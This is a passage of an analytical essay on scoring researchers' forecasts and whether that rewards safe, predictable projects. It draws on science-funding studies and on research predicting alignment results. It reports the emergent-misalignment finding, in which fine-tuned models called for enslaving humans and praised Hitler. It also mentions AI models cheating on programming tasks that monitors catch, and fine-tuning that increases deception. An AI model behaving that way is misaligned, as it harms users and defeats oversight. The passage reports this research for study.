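The table compares three arrangements. In the second, scientists choose the reward rule that suits them best. In the third, an imaginary planner sets the rule to maximize output. Gross and Bergstrom give the outputs and the payoff of 0.40, and the other figures come from solving their equations.

| | Effort and risk visible | Hidden, scientists' own rule | Hidden, planner's rule |
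|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure at full effort | 50% | 37% | 50% |
| Effort | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reward for a failed project | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Reward for a discovery of value 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Scientist's payoff | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The scientists' own rule leads them to produce about a fifth less than they could, but it leaves them better off than the planner's rule would. Gross and Bergstrom argue that academic science largely governs itself, through hiring committees and reviewers, so it will tend to settle on the rule that suits scientists better. Safe research can therefore persist even if nobody is biased against bold ideas.

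They prove that hidden effort reduces risk-taking only for the case where effort affects the chance of publication and not the value of what gets published. They get the same result in a richer example but have no general proof. The model also assumes that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project. Real scientists can combine a risky project with several safe ones, which should make the problem less severe. Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, is not sure of a more basic assumption, that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries. If they are not, a cautious reward system does less harm than the model implies.

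Gross and Bergstrom are hopeful about Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. This protects a scientist whose experiment finds nothing. However, reviewers must like the idea in advance, which may discourage projects that only the scientist believes in.

### Whether risky grants lose their funding

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) have since tested whether risk-takers do worse when their NIH grants come up for renewal. They examined 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, measured risk in four ways based on the papers each grant produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

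| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 |
| Later work cites a paper but ignores its sources | −11.1 |
| Departure from the scientist's own earlier topics | −6.9 |
| Departure from what others in the field study | −4.0 |

These differences amount to declines of 10% to 24% in the chance of renewal, and they remained after the researchers controlled for characteristics of the scientist, the grant and the institution. The penalty was larger for inexperienced scientists and in newer fields, where a funder has the least reason to be sure that a risky idea will fail. Novelty itself was associated with higher renewal rates, so reviewers do not seem to dislike new ideas.

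The result fits Gross and Bergstrom's model but doesn't test its mechanism, because the data contain no measure of effort. It also doesn't show that reviewers rejected these grants, because Azoulay and Greenblatt could see which grants NIH had renewed but not which scientists had applied for renewal. A scientist who has moved to a new topic may prefer to seek a new grant. But the study leaves out projects that never got funding and grants that produced no papers. If reviewers turn down the riskiest proposals at the start, the full penalty is larger than these figures.

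Some penalty might be sensible, since a funder should drop risky projects that are making no progress. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the actual penalty is too large. Among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. But these were the risky grants that reviewers had liked best, so their success is weak evidence of how the rejected ones would have done.

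### Scoring outcomes and scoring predictions

Surgeons and scientists had the same opportunities as forecasters who choose their questions, because they knew things about their own cases that their evaluators didn't. A few bad results could also do lasting damage to their records. But their evaluators judged them on whether things went well, whereas forecasters can get an excellent score when things go badly if they predicted it.

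Suppose a state scored surgeons on their own forecasts of whether each patient would survive. Under a plain Brier average, a patient with a 90% risk of dying would be as good for a surgeon's record as one with a 10% risk. Surgeons would have an incentive to avoid patients with an even chance of surviving, whereas a raw death rate gives them an incentive to avoid the sickest.

A relative score would change the incentives further. In the earlier example, the formula gave all 200 patients a 4% risk, but the surgeon knew that half had a 2% risk and half a 6% risk. On a report card, she gains by operating on the robust patients and loses by operating on the frail ones. If the state instead scored her forecasts against the formula's, she would expect to gain 0.02² = 0.0004 on every patient, robust or frail. She would earn credit for reporting what she knows about her patients' risks rather than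 for using it to choose among them. But a surgeon can influence whether the patient survives, and nobody would want to reward her for correctly predicting a death she could have prevented.

Scoring scientists on their predictions removes the penalty for an honest failure. A scientist who gives a long shot a 10% chance and sees it fail gets a Brier score of 0.01. But a scientist who cared only about their plain Brier average would still avoid the most productive project in Gross and Bergstrom's example, which has an even chance of success, and choose one that was safer or almost hopeless.

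Scoring predictions also gives scientists no reason to work hard. Someone who does nothing all year and predicts that every project will fail gets a perfect score. Under a system that rewards results, the same person gets little or nothing. A funder could reward both, and the forecasts might then help explain why projects failed. If a scientist gives each of ten unrelated projects a 50% chance and all ten fail, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since the odds of that are only about one in a thousand. But an idle scientist could give each project a 5% chance. Ten failures would then be more likely than not even for someone who had worked hard, so the funder would still have to look at the work itself.

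## How well alignment researchers can predict results

Scientists scored on their predictions could switch to near-certain projects only if such projects exist and they can recognise them in advance. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. Several recent studies show how predictable the field's results are, although most tested AI forecasters instead of researchers.

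### A result that surprised the field

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When a researcher asked one for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Training on secure code did not have this effect, and according to the blogger thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, neither did training on insecure code that came with an educational purpose.

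The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the team surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing. Participants rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the team's real results with other plausible ones. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the team's summary, which states without figures that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' hostility to humans and their mention of Hitler.

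Hiding the real results among invented ones was a good idea, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. But participants rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from their answers. The ratings of the real results also mean little without the ratings of the invented ones, since participants may have found many of those surprising too. And the team had come across the effect by chance and been surprised by it, so the survey can show that some important results are hard to foresee, but not how often this happens.

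Researchers who knew about the effect still could not assume it would appear in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. A forecaster who gave each of the 12 a 90% chance of showing it consistently would have had an average Brier score of 0.68, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Two other findings should make the next forecast easier. Larger models were more susceptible, and the misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning its main task.

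### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark for this kind of prediction. It has over 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase a particular failure, such as deceiving or flattering users. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model.

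Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. Chen and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The 17 leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour averaged 0.45.

The researchers' own system reached 0.80. One AI model searches the dataset for corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly they push towards the failure in question. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers: this rating, the dataset's highest rating for any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning.

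The system's Brier score of 0.134 is only somewhat better than the 0.17 it would have got by always forecasting 22%, which is about how often the failure increased in the test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given the same four numbers and had an AUROC of 0.785 but a Brier score of 0.206. It ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant 22% forecast.

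The benchmark shows that some results in this field are much easier to predict than others. Six of the datasets contain ordinary questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and geography, included as harmless controls. An increase counts only if it exceeds the drift from harmless training, so any researcher could tell in advance that "no" should nearly always be the right forecast for these datasets. Betley's experiment also had such a control, the models trained on secure code. Somebody who wanted a good Brier average could predict only the results of control experiments, much as Ben did with his near-certain questions.

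Telling the other cases apart is harder. The system's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the leading models, so they are a fair guide to which outcomes are nearly certain. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the system with human researchers. Their results also cover only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation.

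### Predicting which of two ideas will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested human experts. Each expert was given descriptions of two competing research ideas, such as two methods of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and the names of the benchmarks on which they had already been compared. The expert then had to predict which idea won on more of the benchmarks.

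The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs that annotators had checked by hand. They also recruited 25 experts on language models and assigned five to each of five topics, including alignment. The experts predicted 45 pairs in total and spent about nine minutes on each.

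| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the search tool only | 1,585 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 49% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 64% |

The experts did no better than chance and barely agreed with one another. Each expert's vote matched their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The best experts' 60% accuracy is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on the same 45 pairs. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the most accurate would get 69% right on average.

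Experts may still be able to predict some results. With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their score runs from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues call these pairs a challenging subset, and their own system did worse on them than on the full set. Predicting which of two serious methods will do better is also harder than many predictions a researcher could make about a project, such as whether a new method will beat doing nothing. At most 12 of the 45 pairs were about alignment, too few to draw a separate conclusion about that field.

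For steering, the most important gap is that the experts gave only yes-or-no answers. If they had stated probabilities, we could check whether they did better on the pairs they felt sure about. An expert who is right half the time overall could still know which few results they can predict reliably.

The fine-tuned system's 77% suggests the results were more predictable than the experts' score implies, unless it had seen the answers or found a shortcut. Wen and colleagues tried to rule out both. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The descriptions of the ideas left out results.

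Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and authors seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one, so a model could do well by picking whichever idea looked newer. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it much either. The researchers then had a language model propose other shortcuts, such as favouring ideas with more mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system got 81% right where the shortcut would have picked the winner and 69% where it would not. It apparently relied on some of these features, but they can't explain most of its success.

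As a last check, they tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas from an earlier study whose results had never appeared online, which almost completely rules out leakage. The system picked the winner in 21 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this test supports the main result only weakly.

The comparison with experts was, if anything, a little unfair to the system. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and got credit only if it chose the correct idea both times, while the experts answered once. The same rule may make untrained models look worse than they are, because a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%.

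*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead measures how well people and AI models choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, the participant proposes experiments one at a time, and a separate AI system runs them. Human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

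Those human results came from 24 experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task, so a typical expert would have done worse. Participants saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so someone who predicts badly but learns quickly from mistakes could do well. The tasks also have fast feedback and clear scores, which many questions in alignment lack.

### Agreement about safety proposals

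*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' judgments of safety proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Nobody carried out the proposals, so these figures measure agreement about quality rather than accuracy in predicting results.

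Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if one researcher, after the discussion, felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That person's preference became the correct answer, and scores from researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 77% of the time. According to Anthropic's summary, the benchmark has no other standard of correctness, so the team looked for cases where people agree. This is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it makes the human score depend on the choice of pairs. A model that scores 60% on these pairs might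 well do worse on pairs where researchers disagree.

Even Fable 5's 60% may be partly luck. The team tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the luckiest would have scored about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which suggests some real ability. But the other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

TASTE recorded safety researchers' discussions of proposals and sorted their reasons for disagreeing. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. This suggests that researchers who disagree about a proposal are quite often making different forecasts. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from somebody misreading the proposal.

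The other hint is that, after discussion, researchers who felt strongly confident agreed with outsiders 68% of the time. The figure was between 42% and 59% for lower levels of confidence and for all judgments made before discussion. Researchers seem to have some idea of which of their judgments others will share. This doesn't show that they know which of their forecasts will come true, because a whole field can share the same wrong expectation. If somebody had proposed Betley's experiment in 2024, most researchers might have agreed that it would find nothing.

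### Forecasts of one's own experiments

Steering depends on how well researchers can predict their own experiments, which none of these studies measured. The experts quickly judged ideas written by other people or AI models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that its raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A researcher who has worked on a question for months, and perhaps run a small pilot, should know much more. The experts' near-chance accuracy in Wen's study therefore probably understates how well researchers could pick out safe bets among their own projects.

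The best evidence would be a log of probabilities that researchers wrote down before running their experiments. If they chose which experiments to include, the log would have the same weakness as Kurzweil's list, so they would need to record a forecast for every experiment they ran. Ideally, colleagues would forecast the same experiments, so that readers could tell a good forecaster from one with easy experiments. Betley's team collected other people's expectations, and thezvi praised the team for asking before sharing the results. But the team already knew the results when it chose what to ask about, so its survey isn't such a log.

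Even a complete log would cover only experiments that somebody had thought of. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post from July 2026, gives some idea of how much harder some experiments are to think of than others. Seven AI models were shown only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and asked to propose the missing experiments. A proposal counted if it described the right experiment, even if it predicted the opposite result. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden parts of one paper but only two of seven in another, a follow-up to Betley's work by several of the same researchers. Five of those seven concerned a single technique, so the models may have missed one idea rather than five. With only four papers, the comparison is suggestive at best.

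Emergent misalignment would probably not have appeared in anyone's forecasting log, because its discoverers found it by chance. They could have recorded a forecast for every experiment they had planned, and earned an excellent score, without mentioning the result that made the project important.

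## Would scoring predictions push alignment researchers toward safe projects?

Experienced researchers often choose projects by what they call research taste, a sense of what is promising that they can't fully explain. Funders and junior colleagues can't easily tell good taste from confidence. Recorded predictions could partly check it. As Wen and colleagues point out, deciding which ideas to try first means predicting how experiments will turn out without running them. If a researcher's probabilities are consistently accurate, their judgment deserves some weight even when they can't explain it. But a researcher whose career depended on such a record could improve it by choosing projects with predictable results.

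### From research taste to recorded probabilities

Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that research taste is hard to learn because testing an idea properly often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year. His exercises offer quicker but less reliable feedback. In one, a researcher lists ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss their disagreements. In another, the researcher notices when other people try the same ideas and compares the results with their own earlier expectations. Someone who brainstorms a lot has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's work can test far more of their ideas than they can test themselves. None of the exercises involves assigning probabilities or scoring predictions.

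Olah also quotes an objection to relying on mentors. Christian Szegedy, another machine learning researcher, said that most of his research mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people whose mentors were right. A full record of written probabilities could help settle such arguments, because it would include the ideas that deserved rejection.

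Some researchers already write predictions down. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt recommends estimating how long each task will take and logging the actual time every day. He says people can get better at this within a few weeks, and that his own estimates are off by about 30% on average. Other alignment researchers advise newcomers to predict their experiments' results, and at least one team has recorded its members' predictions throughout a project.

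The closest thing to an organised scheme is at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff can add predictions to their written grant recommendations, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 as true or false, with an average Brier score of 0.217. Dashboards showed individuals and teams how well calibrated they were.

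The staff chose what to predict and usually scored their own predictions. Prieto acknowledges that they may have picked easier events, perhaps without noticing. Their predictions were about as accurate for distant events as for near ones, possibly because they avoided the distant questions that looked hardest. But they did not inflate their records with near-certain successes, since only eight of the scored predictions had a probability above 90%. Some predictions also concerned the funder's own decisions, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant.

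*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested a stricter scheme on six AI models instead of people. It gave the models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five cheap follow-up experiments at a time. For each experiment, the model had to choose a measurable result, set a threshold and state the probability of passing it. The model also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. The models knew that every experiment would be attempted, so the trial can't show what they would have proposed if their scores had affected which experiments they could run.

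None of these schemes makes a researcher's job depend on a score. Nobody seems to have published the argument that doing so would push alignment researchers towards safe projects. It is an inference from the arithmetic of scoring rules and from how surgeons and scientists responded to being judged on outcomes.

### Two projects and their expected scores

Suppose Julia, an alignment researcher, can spend the next few months on one of two projects. The incremental project checks whether a monitor that caught last year's AI model cheating on programming tasks also works on this year's model. There is a 95% chance that it does. The exploratory project tests a new method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. The method has a 30% chance of working. Julia knows both probabilities and reports them honestly.

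Her expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the incremental project and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the exploratory one. Like Ben, she could misjudge the easier option and still get a better score on it. If she gave the incremental project only a 55% chance, her expected score on it would be 0.2075.

Metaculus's Baseline score, where higher is better, gives the same ranking. Julia can expect about 71 points from the incremental project and 12 from the exploratory one. If her employer added these scores instead of averaging them, the exploratory project would no longer lower her record. But if both projects took equally long, she could still expect about six times as many points from the incremental one.

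The table adds a coin toss and a long shot for comparison.

| | Chance of success | Expected Brier score | Expected Baseline score | Expected information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental project | 95% | 0.0475 | 71 | 0.29 |
| Exploratory project | 30% | 0.21 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Coin toss (heads) | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Long shot | 5% | 0.0475 | 71 | 0.29 |

The last column measures how much Julia expects to learn. In information theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so unlikely outcomes carry more. Julia gains 0.07 bits if the monitor works, as she expected, and 4.32 bits if it fails. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected gain of 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits.

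The Baseline score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*). For an honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities, this means

expected Baseline score = 100 × (1 − expected information in bits).

Every extra bit that Julia expects to learn therefore lowers her expected score by exactly 100 points. She can't avoid this by forecasting better, since she already knows the true probabilities. A manager who ranked researchers by average Baseline score would unintentionally reward them for running experiments that teach them little about the questions they predicted.

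According to Kanke, the outcome of a good small experiment should not be obvious in advance, and the researcher's expectation should be accurate enough to act on. A plain score measures that accuracy but penalises researchers for choosing experiments whose outcomes aren't obvious.

### Why information is not the same as value

Reversing the score to reward researchers for information would be a mistake. A coin toss yields a full bit, more than either of Julia's projects, but nobody needs to know the result. *A Quest for Knowledge*, an economic model of research, measures the value of knowledge by how much it improves decisions. By that standard, the result of a coin toss is worthless unless someone has a decision that depends on it.

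The same standard can favour the incremental project. Suppose a laboratory will rely on the monitor unless someone shows that it doesn't work, and that relying on a broken monitor would cost $10 million. Julia's check has a 5% chance of preventing that loss, so it is worth $500,000 on average. If a working method for detecting deception would be worth $1 million, the exploratory project is worth $300,000, although Julia expects to learn three times as many bits from it. If the method would be worth $5 million, the exploratory project is worth $1.5 million and she should choose it. Her expected Brier and Baseline scores are the same in both cases because neither score includes the value of the answer.

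The number of bits also depends on how narrowly Julia words the question. Steinhardt warns that researchers usually learn little about a general approach from a failed experiment, because the experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to implement it. If Julia's new method fails, she learns that her version doesn't work, but a colleague could still succeed with another. Steinhardt therefore sees little point in publishing negative results without insight into why the experiment failed.

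### When a score would change the choice of project

The difference in scores matters only if something Julia cares about depends on it. Suppose her laboratory pays a bonus of $10,000 multiplied by one minus her Brier score. Her expected bonus is $9,525 for the incremental project and $7,900 for the exploratory one. An extra $1,625 probably wouldn't persuade her to give up a chance of discovering how to detect deception. The difference in scores would matter more if only the researchers with the best scores got permanent jobs.

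Science also has rewards that favour risk. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) distinguishes review before a project starts, as with grant proposals, from review once the results are known, as with journal articles. It concludes that the second kind encourages riskier research. If a surprising result can make Julia's reputation, a modest penalty for failing to predict it may not change her plans.

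She must also be able to choose her projects and have some control over the questions that count. If a manager assigns the projects, the score can't affect what she works on. If she had complete freedom over the questions, she would have no reason to change projects, because she could take the exploratory project and predict only that she will finish collecting data by March, though her record then wouldn't measure her taste. The pressure is strongest when everybody has to predict the same kind of thing, such as whether their main result will turn out as hoped, but can still choose their projects.

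Researchers can also make a prediction safer by lowering its threshold, without changing projects. Four of the agents and teams in Kanke's study independently tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three correctly predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points, while the fourth predicted at least 8 and was wrong. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. A researcher who wanted a safer prediction could have set the threshold at 1 point.

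Finally, the worry depends on nobody correcting the scores for difficulty. Correcting them can remove the incremental project's advantage, but it gives researchers new reasons to prefer some projects over others.

### Predictable failures and useful routine work

A plain Brier average pushes researchers away from projects with roughly even chances of success, and towards long shots as much as safe bets.

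In Kanke's results, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. Among experiments that auditors judged valid and faithful to the plan, the results the models had specified occurred in 25% of those from the two OpenAI models and 52% of those from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who knew only these percentages would expect a Brier score of 0.19 on the OpenAI models' experiments and 0.25 on the Anthropic models'. Lower scores are better, so a plain Brier average would have favoured the more adventurous OpenAI models.

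Some of the difference comes from the OpenAI models' stricter tests, which usually required the edge of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the other models' tests usually required only the central estimate to pass. Auditors and novelty judges rated the non-obvious experiments sound, valuable and new at least as often as the others, despite their low success rate. When the specified result didn't occur, reviewers still found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments.

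For human researchers, though, predictable failure is a less attractive way to get a good score, because someone like Julia probably needs some successes too. The incremental project gives her a success and an excellent Brier score 95% of the time, while the long shot usually gives her only the score. If her employer rewards both, she has more reason to choose the safe project, even though the Brier score alone favours neither.

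A push towards incremental work is also not always harmful. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah compares research to a market in which people invest in ideas. Some work on problems that everyone agrees are important, which he considers valuable if it makes an important result arrive even a week or a month earlier. Others, including Olah much of the time, look for problems that the field undervalues. If too few alignment researchers were checking whether known safeguards still worked on new models, a scoring scheme that moved more of them to that work would do some good. But the scheme would not be designed to correct the shortage, so it would keep pushing researchers towards that work after the shortage had ended.

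### Testing the risky part first

Good practice gives researchers a reason to seek out uncertainty. Steinhardt advises them to start with the part of a project that provides the most information per unit of time. Suppose a project needs two tasks, one that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and another that takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If the researcher starts with the 2-hour task, there is a 35% chance that it fails and the researcher can skip the 12-hour task, which saves 4.2 hours on average. Starting with the 12-hour task saves only 0.2 hours on average.

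He used to start with the easy parts and often reached a fundamental obstacle that forced him to abandon the whole plan. After changing his approach, he went from little progress in over a year to one finished project every four months, though he says other changes contributed. He anticipates the objection that this leads to timid research, and says he is not recommending only low-variance ideas. Ruling out bad ideas quickly is partly meant to let researchers try ideas that will probably fail.

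A plain Brier average would reward the opposite order. Suppose Julia's exploratory project has a risky part with a 32% chance of success and a routine part with a 95% chance, so the whole project has about a 30% chance. Each part takes a month, and she predicts its outcome just before starting it. If either part fails, she stops.

If she starts with the risky part, she needs the routine part only 32% of the time. Over many such projects, she spends an average of 1.3 months on each, and her average Brier score is

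(0.218 + 0.32 × 0.0475) / 1.32 = 0.18.

If she starts with the routine part, she goes on to the risky part 95% of the time. She then spends almost two months on each project, but her average score improves to

(0.0475 + 0.95 × 0.218) / 1.95 = 0.13.

The score rewards her for doing routine work that will be wasted in about two thirds of her projects. An employer who also looked at how much she finished would have a good chance of noticing, so this incentive is strongest where the employer looks at little besides the score.

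Pilots also make it unclear when a prediction counts as made in advance. If Julia is allowed to wait to forecast until the risky part has worked, her exploratory project has a 95% chance of success and the same expected score as the incremental one. Ben gained the same way by waiting for the small party's announcement. Asking for a forecast before any pilot would prevent this, but somebody would have to check when the work began.

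### Ways to score researchers

The table compares several designs. The middle column shows how much Julia improves her expected Brier score by choosing the incremental project, if she knows only what other experts know.

| Design | Advantage of the incremental project | Selection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier average | 0.16 | Easy projects and easy questions |
| Score relative to informed peers | 0 | Projects on which she has private knowledge |
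| Score relative to an AI forecaster | Depends on the AI | Projects that the AI forecasts badly |
| Fixed set of other people's experiments | 0 | The organisers' choice of experiments |
| Required prediction for every experiment | 0.16 | Easy projects and extra routine experiments |
| Outsiders' questions about her project | Depends on the questions | Projects the question writers misjudge |
| Private feedback only | 0.16, with no reward attached | Unconscious drift, and choosing whether to show the record |

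### Comparing Julia with her peers

Under a relative score, colleagues would forecast the result of Julia's project too. Economists have built a website for collecting forecasts of research results, so this seems feasible. If her colleagues also say 95% for the incremental project and 30% for the exploratory one, her relative score is zero on both, so the score gives her no reason to prefer the safe one.

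She can do better than zero only if she knows something that her colleagues don't. If she secretly runs a pilot and learns the result before she records her forecast, she scores a perfect 0, while her colleagues' expected scores are 0.0475 on the incremental project and 0.21 on the exploratory one. Her expected lead is more than four times as large on the exploratory project. Against informed peers, private knowledge helps most where the field is most uncertain, so this design could push researchers towards exploratory work. It would also reward somebody like Szegedy for backing ideas that others wrongly dismissed, if he could distinguish them from ideas that were rightly dismissed.

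Unfortunately, colleagues may be uncertain just because a project is obscure. Suppose Julia makes a routine improvement to software that only her team uses. She knows the improvement has a 95% chance of working, but her colleagues say 50%. She can expect to beat them by about 0.20 (0.45²), nearly as much as she would gain from secretly knowing the result of the exploratory project.

A relative score also gives her a reason to keep her pilots secret. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem on forecasting platforms, where sharing information helps competitors. One of the top ten Metaculus forecasters told them he had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money. Organisers of a tournament on AI progress got so few forecasts in its first round that they made participants publish at least three comments in later rounds. Secrecy would do more harm in alignment research, where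 others need to build on the results.

A relative score also doesn't stop Julia from influencing the outcome. If her colleagues predict a 30% chance of success, she can say 0%, do no work and beat them by 0.3² = 0.09 with certainty, while an honest attempt gives her an expected lead of zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that, in his model, removes experts' incentive to manipulate the world with their predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that rules for yes-or-no predictions can make the best report almost honest if the forecaster's influence is limited, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. However, these results concern influence through the prediction itself, not through the forecaster's own work.

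### Using AI forecasters for comparison

AI forecasters could replace the colleagues, which would save much expert time. If everyone used the same model with the same instructions, all researchers would also be judged in the same way. Several benchmarks now test whether AI can do this job. For example, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests how well five leading models predict the scores that 288 machine learning ideas achieved.

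But a weak AI forecaster would bring the original problem back. If it forecasts 50% for every question, Julia can expect to beat it by 0.20 on the incremental project and by only 0.04 on the exploratory one, which restores the incremental project's full advantage of 0.16. This is a realistic danger in alignment research, since a leading model did worse than a constant forecast when Chen and colleagues tested it on predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

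Kanke provides some evidence about how much private knowledge helps. It compared each agent's forecasts with those of a new copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the five planned experiments. The agents had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code, or had worked in teams whose members did so, yet their forecasts were not measurably more accurate. If the same were true of people, their private knowledge would give them little advantage over an AI forecaster with a good description of the project. But a human researcher who has spent months on a problem probably has more private knowledge than these agents did. Julia would also write the description herself and could leave out whatever made the result easy to predict.

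### Other people's experiments

If every researcher forecast the same fifty experiments run by other people, Julia's choice of project would not affect her score. This would turn Olah's exercise of comparing other people's results with one's own expectations into a scored test. If half of the experiments had a 95% chance of success and half had a 30% chance, an honest forecaster who knew these probabilities would expect an average Brier score of 0.13, whatever she worked on herself.

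A fixed set also reduces the influence of luck. On an exploratory project, Julia's forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the method fails and 0.49 if it works. If she finishes three such projects a year, luck will typically move her yearly average up or down by about 0.11. With fifty unrelated experiments of the same kind, luck would typically move the average by less than 0.03.

Organisers could still distort the results through the experiments they choose. If the experiments come from published papers, forecasters can guess that most of the new methods worked, because researchers are less likely to publish failures. Experiments still in progress would be a better source, though the researchers running them might not want to reveal them. A set with many questions on one topic would also favour people who already work on it, and might tempt others to switch to it.

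Forecasting other people's experiments is only part of taste. The agents in Kanke's study forecast better than someone who knew only the base rate. Their favourite experiments also matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they matched more often than the first experiment each agent wrote. Good forecasts therefore don't guarantee a good choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn test that choice more directly. They give everyone the same problem, which prevents people from picking an easy one, but the test can't show whether they would have picked an important one.

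### A prediction for every experiment

A laboratory could instead require a forecast before every experiment, as Kanke did with the AI agents. Researchers then could not leave surprising results out of the record, and readers could see how much of the work had been predictable.

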